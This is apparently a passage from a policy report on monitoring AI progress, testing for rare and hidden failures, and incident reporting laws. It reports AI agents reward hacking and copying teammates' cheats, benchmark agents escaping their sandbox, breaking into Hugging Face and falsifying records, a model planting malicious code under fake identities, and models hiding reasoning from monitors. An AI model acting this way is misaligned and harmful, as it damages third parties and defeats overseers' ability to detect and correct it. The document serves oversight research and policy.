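| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |

Labour here means everything researchers do, including reading, thinking and talking to each other. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve far less. The required gain grows over time because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses it is now about tenfold.

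In October, Anthropic staff reported being about 12 times as fast, on average, with the best internal model. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but the number comes from informal Slack polls answered with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In METR's own survey, reported gains in speed were 1.5 to 2 times as large as gains in value. If the same ratio applied to the Anthropic figure, the gain in value would be roughly 6 to 8 times, which is within the range of 4 to 9.

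In the document it published with Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic described progress as "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI, even though its staff reported a fourfold gain. It thought a doubling would take far more than that. Cotra's assumptions partly support this view. With equal weights, four times the labour doubles algorithmic progress, but if algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement is over whether doubling overall progress takes about 9 times the labour or several times more than that. The answer depends on how much experiments, rather than people, limit research. Anthropic has not published the method behind its estimate.

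### When is a doubling a doubling?

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force since July 2026 sets an alarm threshold for AI speeding up AI research. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative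 than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

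The threshold and METR's estimate use slightly different baselines. METR compared the present with March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow stretch for Anthropic, so twice that rate could be less than twice the company's fastest rate. Counting expected progress is sensible for an early warning, but it gives the company a lot of discretion over when the threshold is met, because outsiders can't see its forecasts.

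A sharp threshold at 2 is also a poor fit for such an uncertain measurement. METR's interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.5 times its central estimate. If those proportions held, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the whole interval was above 2, and a company that waited for that would lose months. Anthropic could instead publish the estimate and its interval each quarter, start preparing at 1.5, and treat anything near 2 as a crossing.

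### Secret evidence and public warnings

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The removed passages contained most of METR's reasons for crediting AI with the bulk of the acceleration.

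Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. This is a better argument than most appeals to trade secrecy, because a report meant to warn of a dangerous race would make the race worse if it helped competitors speed up. Anthropic would also probably have shown METR less if everything METR saw could be published.

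But the company that decides what is too dangerous to publish also profits from keeping it secret. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Some of the missing evidence might also have been safe to publish. Competitors could copy a technique, but from a yearly rate of improvement they would learn mostly that something is working. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions in exchange for getting any report at all, but wants the US Congress to see the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Officials could then check the conclusion without revealing the methods to competitors, provided they kept the document secure.

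METR's main protection is a disclosure rule. Anthropic could remove information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. In the February review, Anthropic had also held a general veto over publication, which it did not use. When a company holds a veto, readers can't tell whether silent evaluators found nothing or were stopped from publishing what they found. With the disclosure rule, they at least know where the gaps are and can ask for someone with legal authority to look.

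The rule does not address delay. METR published its doubts about the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date those doubts concerned. At twice the old pace, 16 weeks is enough for about as much progress as 32 weeks brought before.

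## Finding failures that ordinary tests miss

Capability scores describe what AI systems achieve when they work. A monitor also needs to know how they fail, and ordinary tests miss failures for four main reasons. A failure may be too rare to turn up in a few thousand trials. It may depend on how someone words a request or on where the system runs. It may appear only when many agents work together. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

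### Rare failures

Suppose testers give an agent 3,000 tasks and it never deletes a file it should have kept. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1 percent

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But if people give the agent ten million tasks a day, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 failures daily.

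| Trials without a failure | Highest likely failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The last row equals three days of real use, and few developers could afford that many realistic trials before each release.

Testers can find the failure with fewer tests if they look for the conditions that cause it. Say the agent deletes the wrong file half the time when a disk is full, and one task in 10,000 involves a full disk. That would cause 500 failures a day, yet 3,000 randomly chosen tasks would have only a 14 percent chance of revealing one. Ten tests on a full disk would almost certainly reveal the problem. But testers have to think of trying a full disk, and the best source of such ideas is a record of what went wrong in real use.

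Testing therefore has to continue after release. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, cites unforeseen outputs and gradual changes in behaviour as reasons, but describes the methods as still immature. One option is to have software check every task and people review some of the cases it flags. If the software catches 90 percent of 10,000 daily failures and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other tasks, it will flag about 19,000 cases, 47 percent of them real failures. Reviewers who read 200 flagged cases at random would find about 95 real failures, enough to show that something is wrong. If failures were ten times rarer, only 8 percent of flagged cases would be real failures, and a random 200 would contain about 16.

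### Wording and setting

A model may answer a question correctly and then fail on a version that any person would treat as the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

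Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. A stricter score measures the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 86 percent on that score.

If errors were random, a model that was right 98 percent of the time would get 16 answers right in a row only 72 percent of the time (0.98¹⁶), and a model that was right 96 percent of the time would do so only 52 percent of the time. The lowest of the five real scores was 80.5 percent, so the errors must cluster in particular questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Clustering makes monitoring easier, because testers who find one weak spot can write more variants of the questions that exposed it.

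Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong, so these percentages are not everyday error rates. People answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, but the researchers did not ask them to repeat their answers. The study covered only single replies without tools, so an agent working for hours could be more or less consistent than the models tested.

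Buyers can use the same method to test a system across settings. For example, a hospital could give an image-reading system scans of the same cases from several scanners, and count a case as passed only if the system reads every scan correctly.

### Failures that spread between agents

Testing agents one at a time cannot show how they affect each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on reward hacking, which means earning a pass by exploiting flaws in the grading. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

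When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions and whether each was accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. A follow-up traced the increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In later rounds, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

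Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record contained an accepted cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

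The habit also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a second problem that started with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent, so restarting agents between tasks may be an easy precaution.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

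These rates should not be applied to other systems, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. On a second problem in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But without any change to its weights, a model that rarely cheated alone could cheat nearly every time in a team, so a single-agent result is poor evidence about teams. Vaid recommends letting agents see each other's graded work during evaluations. In real use, deleting a cheat from the shared record should work better than marking it as rejected.

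### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Agents influenced each other on a much larger scale in the hack of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and began to cooperate.

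| Date | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used a forbidden message board, and agents reached the internet | An OpenAI team, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how serious it was |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service | OpenAI's security team, which repaired the service without understanding the wider problem |
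| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The public, but without knowing the source |
| 19 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's security team, after an automatic alert |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and made its role public | Everyone |

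Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first because it was watching the systems under attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system. The company's anomaly detection had flagged the intrusion, and its AI tools reconstructed more than 17,000 actions within hours, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company had first tried frontier models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked work involving malware. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face then knew what the intruder had done, but not who was running it.

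OpenAI had records that could have identified the agents, including their written reasoning, but it was not checking those records. Its monitoring software covered most internal coding agents and many training runs, but not these evaluations. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own network, and the link to Hugging Face emerged only in the investigation that followed. The two companies had to combine their evidence to explain the intrusion, which is one argument for a duty to report incidents.

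OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, sees this as a case for reading agents' reasoning, since the method was not in use and so had not failed. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the software with hindsight for its review of the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had already seen warning signs in May.

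The incident also depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI later found that attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can be more than 100 times rarer when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Tests of the finished product could therefore have looked reassuring while the company's own laboratory was at risk. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

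### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking for information about how the benchmark was scored, more than for the answers themselves. They could already work out the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

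The investigators estimated that they had records of just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the falsification the investigators found was minor and easy to spot, but they could not rule out more successful attempts. They had no transcripts from the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and they did not check OpenAI's account of its response. They also could not question the research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

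The amount of material was another obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although about 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on that model. The model made errors and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. The researchers saw no sign that it lied, but were not confident they would have noticed. The main facts seem reliable because the researchers could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, but the accounts of what the agents intended are less certain.

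### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI had a smaller incident of its own in July. In a hacking test with internet access and some safeguards turned off, a frontier model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to influence the project's maintainer, then tried to hide what it had done. Ordinary security monitoring caught it, according to *Rogue AI agents*, a post by an interpretability researcher. AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), reports that no harm resulted.

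AISI then replayed the scenario with the same model, Claude Mythos 5. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often answered in separate questioning that attacking would be harmful. Asking a model to judge an action is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will take that action. AISI has since tightened the security of its evaluations.

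A monitor that receives only benchmark scores would have missed both incidents, so it should also ask for a report of anything the models did outside their tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

In experiments, some models have evaded oversight or underperformed on purpose. Testers can make a test harder to recognise by basing it on real work. They can then compare the results with logs of what the same model does inside the company. If forbidden actions are much more common in the logs than in the test, the test is missing failures.

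Some tests stage a tempting opportunity for a model to misbehave. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts, and a LessWrong summary of it says experts disagree about the value of these tests. Misbehavior in such a test shows that the model can misbehave, though perhaps only in an artificial situation, and a model that behaves well may have recognized the test.

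### Which evidence a monitor can use

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The other evidence includes the model's written reasoning and its internal activations (the numbers it computes while it runs). If the system is an agent working for its own developer, none of this evidence has to come from customers' conversations.

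Actions are the most dependable evidence, since an agent can't break into a computer without taking some action. But a single command may have an innocent purpose, and the damage may have begun by the time the purpose is clear. Outputs appear even later, and a finished program may contain no sign that the agent cheated.

The reasoning a model writes while working on a problem, often called its chain of thought, can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and then continued. But this evidence is already incomplete. Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat, and the models often did not mention it in their reasoning.

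Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The best earlier model had managed only 6-minute problems. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes on a wider range of tasks. The same group's earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Skill at silent maths reduces how much reasoning a model has to write down, but it doesn't prove that the model can plan a long attack silently.

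The causes are hard to avoid because they are mostly ordinary improvements to models. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning can also give models more control over what they write. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that commercial pressure could make written reasoning less informative. Some safety methods could do the same if they train the reasoning text directly. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

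Developers can recover some of the loss. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power overall. Asking the model follow-up questions also helped, as did letting the checking software reason for longer.

Activations could eventually reveal plans that a model never writes down, since the model still has to compute them. The tools for reading activations are still immature. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques work poorly on long tasks by agents. Investigators also need access to the model itself, so developers should keep any model involved in an incident in a form that outsiders can study under supervision.

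### What a clean test result justifies

A test with no failures is evidence of safety only if the testers thought of the serious threats, used tasks that are good substitutes for the real danger, and drew out the model's full ability. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart set out these assumptions in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They wanted regulators to make developers state and defend them. Development would stop if a test revealed unacceptable danger or if the defence was inadequate.

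Stating the assumptions takes little effort and would expose many weak claims. The rule for stopping is much harder to apply, because nobody can show that a list of threats is complete. Applied strictly, it would halt most frontier development today. Barnett and Thiergart might accept that result, but a regulator without a mandate to halt development needs claims that a developer could prove.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, suggest some. They want independent evaluators to work inside a developer and check specific claims about its monitoring, starting with whether it covers every internal use of AI agents. Next they would check whether it would detect an agent operating out of control, and whether the monitoring software can be trusted. OpenAI would have failed the check on coverage in July, and an evaluator could have discovered this by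 comparing a list of running evaluations with a list of monitored ones. Testing whether the software would detect a rogue agent is harder, because it requires staged incidents, which may not resemble a real one.

A clean result also justifies only a limited amount of use. After 3,000 clean trials, a developer could release the file-handling agent for 1,000 tasks a day. Even at the highest likely failure rate, it would delete a wrong file about once a day. After 30 more days without a failure, the agent would have completed 33,000 tasks, and the highest likely rate would be about 0.009 percent. The developer could then allow 11,000 tasks a day at the same risk. This works only if the developer would notice the failures, the new tasks resemble the old ones and the model stays the same. The developer would have to restart the count after updating the model or deciding to let agents work in teams.

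Gradual release is unsuitable when a single failure would be intolerable, such as giving someone a working design for a biological weapon. In those cases the developer needs safeguards that would prevent the harm even if the tests missed something.

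## Collecting reports and acting on an alarm

When tests miss a failure, someone often notices it anyway. For example, a team at OpenAI had seen agents misbehaving about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A reporting system gives these people a place to send what they know and makes someone responsible for acting on it. It is the main alternative to watching everyone, because it collects information only from people who have already seen something worrying, but it works only if they are willing to speak.

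### Finder, coordinator, defender

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues designed a route for reports about "dual-use" capabilities, which seriously threaten security or public safety but may also help defenders. They based it on a software security practice in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it.

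The finder, whoever first identifies the capability, may be a tester at the developer, a contractor such as METR, a government evaluator or an independent researcher. The finder sends the evidence to the developer and to a coordinator, ideally a government office. The coordinator judges how serious each report is and passes the important ones to defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the danger. These include the agencies that protect power grids and hospitals if the capability is hacking, and companies that make DNA to order if it is biological.

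In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer tests a partly trained model and finds that it can break into critical infrastructure on its own. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA repeats the test and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. The government and the developer then use the model to find and repair flaws. A year later, a rival state builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

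They wrote this in June 2024. What happened with Mythos Preview later followed the first half quite closely, except that Anthropic chose the defenders itself. The second half was too hopeful, because a comparable open-weight model arrived within months and repairs lagged behind. A coordinator might have alerted the right agencies and software maintainers sooner, though it could not have made the repairs much easier.

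A capability also differs from a software flaw because nobody can patch it, and other developers will probably reach it whatever the first one does. Private reporting therefore helps only while attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. The coordinator should find out early whether other companies' models can do the same thing.

The office could be small. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) estimated that a US coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from 5 to 10 companies. Even with 1,000 reports, each could get almost four working days of staff time.

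*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only governments receive commercially sensitive details, such as the design of a coming training run. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive information about test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards, but a developer would receive it only if it contributed its own. This rule gives companies a reason to join, but it also withholds warnings from companies that refuse, which may be the ones most likely to repeat another developer's mistake. The coordinator should probably warn everyone about urgent dangers.

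### What aviation reporting can and cannot show

The best-known precedent began with a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain because its crew had misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's pilots.

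The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is still running.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name and telephone number so that an analyst can call with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details and returns the part of the form with the person's name on it as proof that they reported. If the FAA later discovers a violation by other means, it may record it but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided the pilot reported it within ten days. This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or people who have broken the rules in the previous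 five years.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. They are very good at revealing hazards, such as a confusing runway sign that several crews have misread, but they cannot show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how many people stay silent. Suppose reports of a misread sign rise from 200 a year to 400. The number of mistakes may have doubled, or pilots may have become twice as likely to report them after an article in a union magazine. The count shows only that the mistake happened about 400 times or more.

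A monitor could likewise use reports to discover hidden failure modes in AI, then use tests or a developer's own logs to measure how often they occur. It should not treat a rise in reports as an acceleration, or punish the company that reports most.

Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on the same routes, so one report rarely identifies anyone. Because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, a description of an unusual failure may identify the company and even the team. Pilots also have a personal reason to report, since their own safety is at stake. An AI company that reports a near miss mostly helps its rivals and the public, so it may need more protection than pilots do to be willing to report one.

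### The duties now in law

| | European Union: AI Act and code of practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
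| Recipient | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records requests; anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records requests; anonymous yearly summary from 2028 |
| Highest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

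The European act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. A signatory has 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

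California's definition is much narrower. Under SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), stolen weights and failures of control count as "critical safety incidents" only if they lead to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The hack of Hugging Face injured nobody, which helps explain why the state found that it fell below the threshold.

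SB 53 also leaves a gap below its compute threshold, where it encourages reports but doesn't require them. For most of the Claude models it released in 2026, Anthropic would have had no duty to report a serious incident.

New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the clock starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for an internal inquiry to finish. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that the new office can write detailed rules. The fines in the table come from a summary of the amending bill on BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation.

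California is already reconsidering its law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's tougher bill in 2024. In August, Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards. The next month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the state published its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

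There is no comparable federal duty. The Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace differing state laws, but in November a federal policy was still in the future, and Ziosi and co-authors offered California's experience as evidence to inform it. Both state laws allow the state to let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if it is at least as strict. A weaker federal law could also override the state duties.

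All three laws mainly concern things that have already gone wrong. Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted reports on capabilities because such reports could arrive before any incident. The nearest equivalent in California and New York is a requirement that large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer that discovered a jump just after sending one summary could wait three months to report it in the next. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only six weeks after its staff began using the model, so the public could have heard about it before the state did.

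### Silence, floods and not looking

Companies and researchers have several reasons to stay silent. In interviews with 66 experts, O'Brien and colleagues heard that developers feared leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputation. Researchers feared prosecution, because proving that a model can design an illegal drug might require making the drug. Anyone who wanted to report had no obvious office to contact. California has since opened an online portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, where developers and members of the public can report in confidence.

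The fines are too small to overcome the other reasons. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A European fine could matter more, because 3 percent of a €10 billion turnover is €300 million. Immunity might achieve more than larger fines. SB 53 offers no immunity, so a company that reports an incident may be giving the attorney general evidence against itself. A state could follow the aviation model and promise not to fine a company for a near miss that it reports within ten days, while keeping the fines for concealment.

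Too many reports can be as harmful as too few. If a law is vague and penalizes failure to report, companies are safest reporting everything. O'Brien and colleagues point to the CyberTipline, the US system for reports of child sexual abuse material, which has struggled with the reports it receives. If the proposed AI coordinator received as many reports as NASA does, its 15 staff could spend about 18 minutes on each. California partly guards against this problem by requiring its emergency office to review reports from developers but letting it choose which reports from the public to read. Short standard forms and a few clear examples of what does not need reporting would also help.

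The most serious problem is that a duty to report what a company discovers also gives it a reason not to look. OpenAI was not reading its agents' reasoning and linked them to Hugging Face only on 20–21 July. Even if SB 53 had covered the incident, its 15-day deadline would not have fallen until 4 or 5 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen by 24 July, which is better but still depends on when the company learned the facts. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to look. The European act includes one, since it requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and try to provoke failures, so a developer cannot lawfully avoid bad news by not testing.

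### Employees who speak up

Employees can report problems that their company would rather not disclose. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who discloses a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

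However, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this restriction to late amendments. An engineer who trains a model and notices it hiding its actions may have no protection under SB 53 if safety is not part of their job. California's general labour law would still protect an engineer who reports a violation of the law, but many dangerous things are legal. SB 53 also doesn't protect outside evaluators, because they are not employees.

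European whistleblower law protects contractors as well as staff, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of AI Act violations. In the United States, a Senate bill from May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would create federal protection for people who report AI dangers. Widening protection would reduce privacy very little, because the extra reports would come from people describing their own workplace. It would also lead to some mistaken or malicious complaints, so the recipient should look for logs or test results before acting.

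### What an alarm should set off

A report is useful only if it leads to action, and planning that action in advance saves time. In the earlier example of a 20-week warning, planning ahead would have saved the 5 weeks spent reaching agreement, and defenders would have finished a week early instead of 4 weeks late.

Developers' own plans are mostly too vague to guide a response to an alarm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. On major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" and leave unclear who makes the final decision. A company that matched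 the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could close much of the gap without new research.

These scores measure what companies have written, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. But SB 53 makes the wording matter more, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. That gives companies a reason to make weaker promises, such as to "consider" something, because those are harder to break.

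A useful plan specifies who acts, what they do first and when the response ends. The table outlines one for three kinds of alarm, using steps like those O'Brien and colleagues list.

| Alarm | First step | Next step | End of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model shows a dangerous capability in a test | The developer restricts access and tightens security around the weights | A government evaluator repeats the test, and defenders begin repairs | The evaluator finds that the alarm was false, or defenders finish the urgent repairs |
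| An agent escapes from its test environment | The developer cuts off its network access and preserves its logs | The developer warns possible victims and lets outside investigators study the logs | Investigators explain the escape, and the developer closes the route |
| General capability rises well above its trend | The monitor asks developers for their forecasts | Evaluators test the next models earlier in training | Two further top models show whether the rise is continuing |

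The first steps after an alarm should be inexpensive and easy to reverse, because many alarms will be false. Restricting access to a model for three days while someone repeats a test does little damage if the original result was wrong. Stopping a large training run costs much more, so it should require stronger evidence, unless waiting for that evidence could allow irreversible harm.

### A score modelled on bank regulation

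Some of this could be automatic. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system for models that developers use internally. It is based on Basel III, the banking rules that regulators wrote after the 2008 financial crisis. These rules require banks with riskier loans to keep a larger cushion of shareholders' money. Regulators also watch for risks building up across many banks, which no single bank would see.

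One of the proposal's two layers adapts the route by which reports pass from a finder to a coordinator and then to defenders, with separate groups of defenders for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. The coordinator would also look for patterns across companies, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two developers' models.

The other layer sets safety requirements that rise with a model's risk. Its main measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), which estimates how much damage a model could do if it behaved badly:

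ECAR = C × A × R

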